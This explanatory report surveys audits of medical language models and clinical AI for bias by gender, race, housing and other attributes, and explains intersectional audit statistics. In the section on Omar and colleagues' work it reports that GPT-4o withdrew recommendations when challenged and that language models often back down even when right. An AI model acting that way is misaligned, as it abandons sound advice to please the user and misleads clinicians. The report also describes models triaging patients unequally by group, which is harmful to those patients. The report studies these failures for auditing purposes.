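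*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on cases built from a Boston hospital's emergency records. The models assigned one of five urgency levels to each case in 9,346 pairs, where the two versions differed only in the patient's gender and first name. GPT-4.1 Nano changed the urgency level in 9.9% of pairs and Nemotron 3 Super in 43.8%. Nemotron's changes were nearly balanced, with slightly more against men. When DeepSeek V3.1 rated the two versions differently, it gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man.

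The researchers decided in advance that a flip rate of 5% would count as sensitivity to gender. All five models exceeded 5%, but an unstable model could do so simply when rerun on the same input. The evidence for Gemini 3 Flash is more convincing because its flip rate was 11.7%, compared with a measured noise floor of 0.4%, and fell to 0.5% when the researchers removed the patient's name, age and gender.

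### Emergency cases in 32 versions

The audit by Omar and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, is the best-known counterfactual test of medical language models. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), from the researchers' own institution, reports that the audit tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million outputs. Half the cases were real and half synthetic, according to the trade publication TechTarget.

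According to UCSF's summary, the models more often sent patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. The models also recommended advanced tests such as CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often told low-income patients that they needed no further tests. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for others, and that the main patterns held in all nine models after correction for multiple statistical tests.

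A ratio like "six to seven times" should be reported with the underlying rates. It could describe rates of 5% and 32%, or 0.5% and 3%, and the first difference would affect far more patients.

In the 2024 preprint, which used 500 cases, the effect depended on the question. For each model, Omar and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between each group's average score and the unlabeled patient's score, then averaged these differences over all 23 groups.

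| Question | Smallest average gap | Largest average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the case urgent? | 0.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| How much further testing? | 0.3% (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.2% (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2 72B) |
| Send home, observe or admit? | 1.0% (Gemma 2 27B) | 2.4% (Phi-3.5 mini) |
| Is a mental health assessment needed? | 2.2% (Gemma 2 9B) | 25.0% (Qwen2 72B) |

The values in the first three rows are small enough for noise to matter. Because the score ignores direction, random gaps can't cancel out, so even an unbiased model would score above zero. Suppose a model changes 10% of its urgency answers on a rerun. Over 500 cases, chance would typically move a group's average by √(0.10 ÷ 500), or 1.4 percentage points, and the average gap would be about 1.1 points, which is in the middle of the first row's range. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that they did not control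 for variation between runs.

In the pooled results from all nine models, a few small effects on urgency did reach significance. Black, unhoused, Native American and transgender labels raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. These findings are plausible but weak. GPT-4o and both Qwen models showed gaps of more than 20 points on mental health, which chance can't explain.

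Some of the preprint's examples make those large gaps harder to interpret. In one, a 45-year-old has lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models did not recommend a mental health assessment until the researchers added a label, and then recommended one for bisexual, gay or lesbian, non-binary and transgender patients. They also recommended one for patients labeled "heterosexual", as happened in four of the five examples. Two physicians found no clinical reason for an assessment in such cases. Over the whole test, LGBTQIA+ patients got the recommendation much more often than heterosexual ones, but part of the effect seems to come from mentioning sexual orientation at all in a case about back pain.

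The researchers also challenged GPT-4o on 40 cases in which a label had triggered the recommendation. In 30 of them, the model cited the patient's group as a reason. It withdrew the recommendation in 20 of those 30 cases and in four of the other ten. Language models often back down when challenged, even when they were right, so these withdrawals are weaker evidence of self-correction than they seem. A fair test would also have challenged some well-founded recommendations.

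Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5. They used 500 cases with 32 labels and an unlabeled control, and asked the same four questions. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o overall and seemed worse on several measures. It recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o did so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. Noise would leave at least a few cases without the recommendation, so a rate of 100% suggests that the model applied something like a fixed rule of recommending screening whenever the label appeared, whatever the complaint. The section "Deciding whether a difference is unfair" discusses whether such a rule harms patients.

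### Exam questions and trial matching

Ji and colleagues tested eight attributes, including homelessness, illiteracy and disability, by adding them as labels to medical text. They added the labels to medical exam questions and counted wrong answers. They also added them to patient notes that a model had to match with suitable clinical trials, and scored the ten trials it ranked highest, with 100% for a perfect ranking. The paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

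The researchers used both "Black" and "African American" as labels, so comparing the results for the two is a useful check on noise. The terms aren't perfect synonyms, but a model that treated Black patients unfairly should treat both labels alike.

| Model and task | "Black" | "African American" | "White" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, trial-matching score | 73.2% | 74.1% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trial-matching score | 68.8% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
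| Mistral v0.3, trial-matching score | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4, wrong answers | 18.4% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong answers | 22.0% | 21.8% | 21.7% |
| Mistral v0.3, wrong answers | 21.4% | 21.6% | 21.2% |

GPT-4's error rate on questions was 0.3 percentage points higher when the patient was described as "Black" than as either "White" or "African American". Its trial-matching scores were the only ones that clearly differed more between races than between the two synonyms, and they were lowest for the White patient. Llama's trial-matching score was 72.6% for "Asian" and 69.2% for "East Asian", a gap of 3.4 points. Its highest and lowest scores across all racial labels were 4.9 points apart, so wording could account for most of that spread.

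The social labels had much larger effects. GPT-4 got 17.3% of the unlabeled questions wrong, but 28.7% with the label "homeless" and 32.2% with "disabled". With "low income", its error rate fell to 12.6%. The 15-point increase for "disabled" is far larger than the differences between synonyms. Still, such uneven results are hard to explain by prejudice alone, and an auditor would want to confirm that every label was added to the same set of questions before interpreting the results.

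The researchers also proposed a remedy called EquityGuard. It retrains a model so that versions of a case that differ only in a social attribute get similar internal representations, the lists of numbers from which the model produces its answer. EquityGuard evened out trial matching across race and sex labels, shrinking the gap between Llama's highest and lowest scores from 4.9 points to 0.7.

The preprint describes the results for the other attributes as more consistent too. Its own table of trial-matching scores doesn't support this for Llama.

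| Label | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Mistral v0.3 before | Mistral v0.3 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LGBT+ | 57.4% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 63.3% |
| Low income | 81.3% | 89.8% | 73.4% | 56.7% |
| Unemployed | 83.4% | 87.4% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Disabled | 79.1% | 59.9% | 50.4% | 56.9% |
| Illiterate | 58.5% | 64.0% | 57.9% | 61.0% |
| Homeless | 66.8% | 71.3% | 65.4% | 68.8% |
| Highest minus lowest | 26.0 points | 29.9 points | 23.0 points | 18.8 points |

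Llama's scores rose for five labels, but its score for disabled patients fell by 19 points, and the spread between labels widened. Mistral's spread narrowed because its lowest score, for disabled patients, rose by 6.5 points, but its score for low-income patients fell by almost 17 points and became the new lowest. On the exam questions, EquityGuard reduced wrong answers for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and social label, but the spread grew by about two points in both models, so they became generally more accurate but less even-handed.

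The preprint also reports that two fairness measures for Llama improved by 28% and 32% on average. An average over many labels can improve even if the results for one group get much worse, so a hospital considering such a method should ask for each label's result.

### Race and sex in pain cases

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Omar and colleagues. It tests whether models repeat a well-documented bias among American clinicians, who give Black and Hispanic patients less pain treatment than White patients. The models read a case, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided about opioids. The patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and the researchers compared each of the other seven patients with the White man.

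The studies stated race and sex with a label ("a 38-year-old Black woman") or implied them with a cue (the patient's name). The first study ran four small models on six cases. The second covered 17 models in 24 configurations, counting a model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two configurations. It added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set that a clinician wrote for this kind of test.

None of the 1,386 comparisons in the second study was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and in all six the Black patient got a higher pain rating or more offers of opioids than the White man. The largest difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points out of 10.

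The pain ratings are good evidence of similar treatment, because for 237 of the 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases, the data rule out any difference larger than a quarter of a point. Patients with chronic pain usually need a change of about two points to notice an improvement. Llama 3.2's result means little, though, because it gave each of the six original cases one fixed rating, whoever the patient was, so its ratings could not reveal bias.

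The results for opioid decisions are less certain. The first study couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, the researchers could rule out differences larger than about 16 points for every comparison, but smaller ones could still exist. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for a higher rate in any other group. The clinician's reference answer in all 50 cases is to offer the drug at the low dose, so the test can't show whether a model withholds opioids when it should.

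The researchers also measured the noise floor, which is how much a model's decisions vary by chance. A language model uses random numbers as it writes, and a "seed" fixes which ones. The table shows how often the four small models changed their decision about a strong opioid when the prompt contained a label.

| Model | Same patient, new seed (noise floor) | Different patient, new seed | Different patient, same seed |
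| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% | 2.9% |

Changing the patient's race or sex altered nearly a fifth of Gemma's opioid decisions, but rerunning the same patient altered almost as many, so the middle column alone overstates the label's effect. The last column is lower because fixing the seed removes much of the randomness, so comparing it with the first column doesn't show what the label did. However, two of the models in the second study did not accept a seed, and fixing it made no difference for about half of the configurations that did.

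Names are another source of error. Gemma rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than the White man's, but the researchers used two names for each group, and nearly all of the difference came from one of the White man's names. The average gap was 0.13 points when he was called Greg Baker and 0.01 when he was called Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men. They did not formally test the difference between the names, so this example illustrates the risk but does not prove that the name caused the gap.

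The audit has other limits. The researchers wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results. A language model drafted the six original cases, and no clinician reviewed them. Each prompt was short and required a short answer in a fixed format, which may suppress a bias that would appear in a longer reply.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree mostly because they asked different types of question. In the preprint by Omar and colleagues, labels changed the answers about urgency, testing and admission by one or two points on average. The large effects came from the mental health question, and the pain audit had no such question. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* later reported the same split in the OpenEvidence chatbot, which was consistent on triage, tests and treatment but recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of responses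 about unhoused patients, compared with 9% when the case gave no label.

Mental health questions don't always produce this pattern. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, used 100 cases of dizziness, ran each prompt ten times, and found that unhoused and Black transgender patients got fewer mental health referrals. An auditor therefore can't infer the direction of an effect from an earlier study, even for the same label and a similar question.

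The form of the question also affects the results. The pain audit cites an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction, and switching from rating the applicants to ranking them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

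The audits also tested different attributes. The pain audit varied only race and sex, whereas the largest effects in Omar and colleagues' preprint came from housing, sexual orientation and gender identity. In another triage study, which the pain audit cites, Jarrett and colleagues tested both kinds of attribute. They found that homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not.

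The two audits may not conflict on race. In the preprint, labeling a patient "Black" changed urgency by less than two points, and the pain audit couldn't have detected an effect that small on opioid decisions. The effects were also in the same direction, since the models rated Black patients as slightly more urgent in the preprint and their pain as slightly worse in the pain audit.

Newer models have done better than older ones on some tests of bias but not on others. The original Q-Pain study found significant differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, while the same cases produced almost none in 2026. This is some evidence that newer models account for the better result. But GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on Omar and colleagues' cases. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked models to invent typical American patients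 with each of 18 conditions. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was too high by 44 percentage points with o3-mini and by 31 with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for the older GPT-4.

The difference between labels and cues probably explains little here. Omar and colleagues used labels, and the pain audit found no disadvantage for minority patients with either labels or names. The small advantage for Black patients was weaker with names than with labels, which would make sense if models had learned in training to be careful when a prompt states someone's race.

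In other audits, the choice of cue can decide the result. Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews separated the gender word from the first name. Swapping only the gender word led DeepSeek to give women less urgent ratings. The same swap had no one-sided effect on Gemini, where the disadvantage for women appeared only when the name changed too. An audit that changed only the gender word would therefore have missed the problem in Gemini.

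Noise can account for small effects in an audit without reruns, such as those on urgency in the 2024 preprint, but not for GPT-5 recommending screening every time the patient's description included certain labels.

### Bias that arrives through the wording of a note

All these audits change who the patient is. A hospital note also shows what its writer thought of the patient. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up that attitude. They wrote neutral notes for patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then added phrases that doubted, blamed or insulted the patient. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"

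All nine models chose less intensive care after reading the stigmatizing versions. A single stigmatizing sentence changed decisions, and more sentences changed them further. Letting the models reason at length before answering reduced the effect somewhat, more than having them first rewrite the note in neutral language.

Two features of the design probably make the effect look larger than it is. The scoring gave the most points to the most treatment, which isn't always the best care. Some of the paired phrases also describe different facts. The same patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the neutral note but "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" in the other, and a careful doctor might respond differently to those two histories. Still, the effect's direction was the same in every model and for every condition.

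This matters for audits of social determinants because staff may write such sentences more often about some groups than others. A model could then treat homeless patients worse even if the word "homeless" did not affect its output, and invented cases without these sentences would not reveal the problem. An auditor can check for this by adding phrases from the hospital's own notes to a separate set of copies of the neutral case.

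### Which models the audits tested

Most of these results describe models that their developers have since replaced.

| Audit | Models | Superseded by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omar and colleagues, 2024 preprint | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen2 (7B and 72B), Gemma 2 (9B and 27B), Phi-3 medium, Phi-3.5 mini | All |
| Omar and colleagues, retest | GPT-5 | Yes |
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 8B, Mistral v0.3 | All |
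| *EQUITRIAGE* | DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 Nano, Mistral Small 3.2, Nemotron 3 Super | At least Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4.1 Nano |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5.0 | At least the GPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models |
| The pain audit | 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam | Many, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GLM-4.6; Beam dates from October 2026 |

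Old results can still apply, because some hospitals run downloadable models on their own computers and may keep one for years. Even then, the version number alone doesn't fully identify what an audit tested. The pain audit ran Gemma 3 12B in two forms, a compressed copy on a local computer and a fuller copy through an online service. The two gave almost identical pain ratings, but the online copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. The compression, software and provider all differed, so the cause is unclear.

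For a hospital, this means auditing the exact model, settings and supplier it will use, and repeating the audit when any of them changes. The expense is small, as all the answers collected from commercial services for the pain audit cost less than $15 in total.

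## Testing combinations of attributes

An audit that tests race and sex separately can pass a model that fails Black women. An intersection is a group defined by two or more categories, and the argument for examining such groups in their own right comes from employment law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that American courts treated race and sex discrimination as separate matters, judging race claims by what happened to Black men and sex claims by what happened to White women.

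In one of her cases, five Black women sued General Motors over seniority-based layoffs. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a later recession. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, though all of them were White. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the women join another race discrimination case against the company. It also refused to let them sue specifically as Black women, fearing that this would create new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The Section 1557 rule bans discrimination by any combination of its six attributes, which rules out that reasoning for US health programs.

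A second case had the opposite problem. A Black woman at Hughes Helicopters claimed that the firm discriminated in promotions, but the courts would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she could use only statistics about Black women. There were so few of them that two more promotions would have raised their number among supervisors to the expected level, and the court found no proof of discrimination. Auditors face the same two problems, since merging groups hides the results for people at an intersection, while separating the groups leaves too few people to prove a disparity.

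Crenshaw wrote about how institutions produce particular kinds of disadvantage, a broader subject than error rates. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) acknowledges that comparing a model's behavior across combined groups captures only a narrow, measurable part of her idea.

### How single-attribute tests miss a group

Suppose a readmission model misses the following shares of returning patients. The figures are invented, and the four groups have equal numbers of returning patients.

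| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Black | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Both races | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The audit finds no gap by race or by sex, although the model misses White women and Black men twice as often as Black women and White men. Researchers call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. The differences are unlikely to cancel exactly in real data, but partial cancellation can easily shrink a gap until it falls within the hospital's tolerance.

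Comparing only Black women with White men, as some studies do, wouldn't help here either. The model misses 10% of each.

### Added disadvantage and interaction

In the next example, the model serves Black women worst.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 10% | 14% |
| Black | 15% | 30% |

The model misses 10% of White men. Being a woman adds 4 percentage points to the miss rate among White patients, and being Black adds 5 among men. If the two disadvantages added up, the model would miss 10 + 4 + 5 = 19% of Black women. It misses 30%, and the extra 11 points are the interaction.

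If the rate for Black women is 19%, closing the race and sex gaps would probably also fix the problem for them. If it is 30%, the auditor has to look for a cause that affects Black women in particular. Even at 19%, where race and sex don't interact, the model can still be unfair, because that rate is nearly twice the rate for White men.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on whether the auditor adds or multiplies the effects of race and sex. The rate is 10% for White men, 14% for White women and 15% for Black men. Adding the differences gives an expected rate of 19% for Black women, while multiplying the ratios gives 21% (10% × 1.4 × 1.5). An observed rate of 20% would be higher than expected on the additive scale and lower than expected on the multiplicative scale. The additive scale is usually better for an audit because percentage points convert directly into numbers of missed patients.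 The auditor should choose the scale in advance and name it in the report.

Interactions are also harder to detect than ordinary gaps. The calculation combines four uncertain rates:

interaction = (Black women − Black men) − (White women − White men)

With four equal groups, the estimated interaction has about twice the standard error of a simple gap by race or sex, so detecting it takes about four times as many patients as detecting a gap of the same size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 11-point interaction above, the auditor would need about 355 returning patients in each group. If one patient in ten returns, that requires roughly 14,200 discharges, split equally among the groups. Real hospitals would need more because their groups are unequal.

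### Too many groups for the data

Every added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Seven race categories, two sexes and six yes-or-no attributes, such as disability and unstable housing, make 7 × 2 × 2⁶ = 896 groups. If a hospital's 50,000 patients were split evenly among them, each group would have about 56 patients and, with a 10% outcome rate, fewer than six positive cases. At a miss rate of 20%, the minimum detectable effect would be about 47 percentage points, even against a much larger comparison group.

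Patients aren't spread evenly across the groups. If each of the six yes-or-no attributes applied to one patient in ten, independently of the others, about 26,600 patients would have none of them. The expected number with all six would be 0.05, even before dividing patients by race or sex. Disadvantages tend to occur together, so the real number with all six would be higher, but most of the 896 groups would still be very small or empty.

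Published studies reach this limit with far fewer groups. *Advancing diagnostic equity through artificial intelligence chest radiograph screening for osteoporosis* divided people by sex, age and body mass index into 12 groups, one of which had only five people, all underweight men. Among 24 underweight women aged 50 or over, the model found every case of osteoporosis, but the confidence interval ran from 63% to 100%, the range expected if there were eight cases. Even single attributes can produce small groups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, and 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases.

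An audit can limit its comparisons to combinations that include a minimum number of patients. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* (Iscoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) used records of 149,449 emergency visits and compared only the 19 combinations of age, sex, race and ethnicity with at least 2,000 patients. In all 19, the model had fewer missed cases and fewer false positives than physicians, whose diagnoses the researchers inferred from records and prescriptions. The result for missed cases follows from the design, because the researchers chose the cut-off that kept the model's missed cases below the physicians' in every group.

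The minimum size makes each comparison more reliable, but it excludes the patients an intersectional audit is meant to examine. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made only 488 of the visits, so no group of them could qualify. Asian patients made 2,275 visits and almost certainly had no qualifying group once they were divided by age and sex. The study compared combined groups but did not test for interaction between attributes.

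### A few intersections fixed in advance

The simplest response is to choose two or three intersections before seeing any results and explain how the model could fail for each. In the readmission audit, disability combined with living in a deprived area is a good candidate. A patient who has trouble walking can manage if the pharmacy is nearby, and a patient without a disability can travel to a distant one. A patient who has trouble walking and lives far from a pharmacy may go without medication, which neither attribute alone would predict.

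The auditor then takes four steps:

1. Count the positive cases in all four groups that the two attributes form.
2. Calculate the smallest gap and the smallest interaction that the data could reveal.
3. Report the miss rate in each of the four groups, with its interval.
4. Compare the rate at the intersection with the rate that addition predicts.

If 10% of 10,000 patients are disabled and 20% live in deprived areas, about 200 belong to both categories, unless the two are related. If 10% of those patients return, the auditor has only about 20 cases to work with, and may have to pool several years of data or call the result inconclusive.

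A short list keeps the number of tests low and makes each result easy to interpret, but it limits the audit to problems someone has already imagined. Few auditors would have listed White women and Black men as the groups at risk in the first example. When there are only four groups, an auditor should report all four rates, whichever group prompted the test.

### Sharing information between groups

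Multilevel models estimate results for small groups partly from the rest of the data. Social epidemiologists use a version called "multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy", or MAIHDA. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on 33,000 simulated people in 384 groups, formed from sex, race, education, income and age. The outcome is HbA1c, a blood measure of sugar control.

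The analysis begins by giving every combination of categories its own code and treating it as a place to which people belong, much as pupils belong to schools. The first model contains no attributes:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the outcome of person i in group j, β₀ is the overall average, uⱼ is the difference between the group's average and the overall average, and eᵢⱼ is the difference between the person's outcome and the group's average. In the simulated data, 9.4% of the variation lies between groups.

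The model doesn't take each group's average at face value. It mixes that average with the overall one, giving the group's own data this weight:

Rⱼ = σᵤ² ÷ (σᵤ² + σₑ² ÷ nⱼ)

The variance between groups is σᵤ², the variance within them is σₑ², and nⱼ is the size of group j. The model pulls estimates for smaller groups more strongly toward the average. This makes an auditor less likely to be misled by a group of five people whose results look bad by chance.

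The second model adds each attribute separately and predicts each group's result as if the attributes did not interact. What remains in uⱼ is the interaction. In the tutorial, the separate attributes account for 91% of the variance between groups. A conventional regression would need 384 coefficients to describe every combination, while this model needs 13 coefficients and one variance.

An auditor could apply the same method to a readmission model by taking only the patients who returned and using "missed" or "flagged" as the outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, the method adds effects on the log-odds scale. With the rates of 10%, 14% and 15% from the earlier example, this predicts 20.5% for Black women, while adding the differences in rates directly predicts 19%. Evans and colleagues recommend converting the results back into probabilities, with and without the interaction, and reporting the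 difference.

The averaging that stabilizes the estimates also causes the main drawback. In the second model, it pulls the estimates for small groups toward the prediction without interaction. The table applies the formula to the tutorial's variances.

| People in the group | Weight on the group's own average, first model | Share of an observed interaction kept, second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
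| 5 | 34% | 4% |
| 20 | 67% | 15% |
| 100 | 91% | 47% |

Even for a group of 100, the model keeps less than half of the observed interaction. If nearly all the small groups belong to one minority, the model will understate interactions for that minority in particular. Failing to find an interaction is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Evans and colleagues warn that MAIHDA "does not entirely avoid" the problem of small groups, and they advise merging categories where theory allows it. Simulations have given accurate results with as few as ten people per group on average, but only under selected conditions. The 896 groups above would have fewer than six positive cases each.

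*Social inequalities and the risk of multimorbidity in Mexican adults* reports that 24.6% of the variation in having several long-term illnesses lay between groups, and that the separate effects of sex, age, schooling, social security and work explained all of it. The groups differed a great deal, but the analysis found that disadvantages added up without interacting. Evans and colleagues stress that such a finding doesn't refute intersectionality, since people can have experiences particular to their group even when one outcome shows no statistical interaction.

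Researchers also disagree about how to interpret these models' results. *Understanding unequal ageing* reports that Lizotte and colleagues dispute the usual interpretation of MAIHDA's results as evidence about intersectional disadvantage, while Evans and colleagues call these concerns unfounded. An auditor can avoid part of the dispute by publishing each group's raw count and rate beside the model's estimate.

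Similar methods exist in research on AI fairness. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) proposed averaging several models to estimate fairness, and the uncertainty in that estimate, when there is little data on combined groups. Its case study was about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, so it provides no evidence about medical systems.

### Searching for the worst-served group

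A third approach uses an algorithm to search for the group that the model fails most. The algorithm can leave out attributes that don't matter, so it might return "women on Medicaid" without specifying race or housing. If each attribute can be set to one category or left open, the seven races, two sexes and six yes-or-no attributes yield 17,495 possible groups. A computer can check them all, but with many more attributes it would need shortcuts. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) is part of the research on such methods.

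A basic search for missed cases works as follows:

1. Divide the patients at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, give every possible group a score, such as the number of missed patients beyond what the overall miss rate predicts.
3. Keep the group with the highest score.
4. Shuffle the misses at random among the returning patients and repeat the search many times, to learn how bad the worst group looks by chance.
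5. Test the chosen group once in the second half.

The last two steps are essential because a search across many groups will find high miss rates even when the model is fair. Suppose a fair model misses 20% of returning patients in every group, and an auditor tests 896 groups with six returning patients each. By chance alone, the model should miss at least five of the six in one or two groups. An auditor who published the worst raw rate would report that this fair model misses at least 83% of returning patients in some group.

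The search can also overlook small groups. If the model misses 90 of 300 patients in a group where the overall rate predicts 60, the group scores 30, the number of misses above the prediction. A group of six in which the model misses every patient scores only 4.8. Other scoring rules weigh size differently, but none can make six cases strong evidence. When the search does find a group, such as rural men who speak Spanish and have private insurance, auditors may be unable to explain the result. A search is therefore most useful for suggesting which intersections the next audit should specify in advance.

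### Evidence from risk models and chest X-rays

Studies often report larger gaps for combined groups than for single attributes. In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) rebuilt a published model that predicts strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The gap in true positive rates was 1.8 percentage points by race, 3.2 by gender and 9.4 across the four combinations of race and gender.

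Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. The rate for all Black patients is an average of the rates for Black men and Black women, so it always lies between them. The gap between the best-served and worst-served of the four groups can therefore never be smaller than the gap by race or by gender. Random error widens it further, because rates estimated from smaller groups vary more. An auditor should expect a larger gap at the intersections even from a fair model.

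Souligne and Subbian checked for this by comparing the observed gaps with those expected if patients were assigned to groups at random. The two were comparable for the stroke model and for most gaps in a second model, which predicts bleeding in people who take certain antidepressants. The second model's cohort had 183 Asian patients, and at the overall rate of 5.2% only about ten of them would have had a bleed. The researchers suggest that differences between groups in illness, medication or social conditions explain the gaps, but chance alone may explain gaps no larger than those between random groups. Their test shows whether a combined group stands out, but not whether its disadvantage exceeds the sum of those linked to each attribute.

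The best-known medical study of intersections is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained models on three public chest X-ray datasets, separately and together, with 707,626 images in all. They counted how often each model labeled a sick patient healthy. In the Boston data, this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients on Medicaid and those under 20. When the researchers paired attributes, the highest rates were for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

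The paper describes these biases as "compounded", but the researchers compared rates between groups and did not test whether attributes interact. The separate disadvantages linked to each attribute, added together, could explain the whole pattern. The researchers left out groups with 15 or fewer members, and the smallest remaining intersections did not consistently have the worst rates. One dataset reversed the pattern, with higher rates for men and for patients over 80, though the sample of patients over 80 was small.

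The groups with the most missed illness also had the fewest false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, since random noise would raise both kinds of error. But they also note that far fewer patients under 20 were sick. A well-calibrated model will call more people healthy in a healthier group, as in the earlier housing example, so this difference could also explain the pattern. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in the same journal, in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, that biases in the datasets make such results hard to interpret.

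Later studies found the same kind of gap with newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three radiologists with a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. On 666 images from California, the model's rate of missed disease varied more between groups than the radiologists' did, especially between White men and Black women. The paper gives a p-value with 205 zeros after the decimal point for one such comparison, but so few images can't support that much certainty. If they had the same makeup as the full dataset, only about 17 would show Black women, and not all of those women would have the disease in question.

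Yang, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study of 3,456 X-ray models also compared White men with Black women. For a collapsed lung, models with a smaller gap between these two groups in Boston tended to have a larger one at other hospitals. Neither study tested interaction, and comparing only these two groups can't test it, because the auditor also needs the rates for White women and Black men to calculate the result expected if the effects of race and sex simply add together.

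*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) measured the gap between the best-served and worst-served intersectional groups. The gap was 12 points in the California data and 61 in the Boston data, and training first on artificial X-rays reduced them to 10 and 52. This measure always picks the two extremes, so its value, including the alarming 61 points, depends heavily on the number and size of the groups. It also compares combined groups without testing whether the attributes interact.

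### Factorial tests of language models

A counterfactual audit avoids the shortage of patients. In a full factorial test, the auditor writes a version of the case for every combination of the chosen categories. Suppose a chatbot recommends a mental health assessment at these invented rates, and 10% of the time when the case has no label.

| | "Has a stable home" | "Unhoused" |
| --- | --- | --- |
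| "White" | 10% | 30% |
| "Black" | 12% | 32% |

The word "unhoused" adds 20 points for both races, so there is no interaction. An auditor who tested only the label "Black unhoused" against the unlabeled case would find a gap of 22 points and might attribute it to the combination, although "unhoused" alone accounts for 20 of those points.

The auditor gives the model all four versions of each case several times. For each case, they subtract the effect of "unhoused" on the model's output for the White patient from its effect for the Black patient, then average the results over the cases. Because the calculation uses four noisy rates, it needs more runs than a comparison of two labels.

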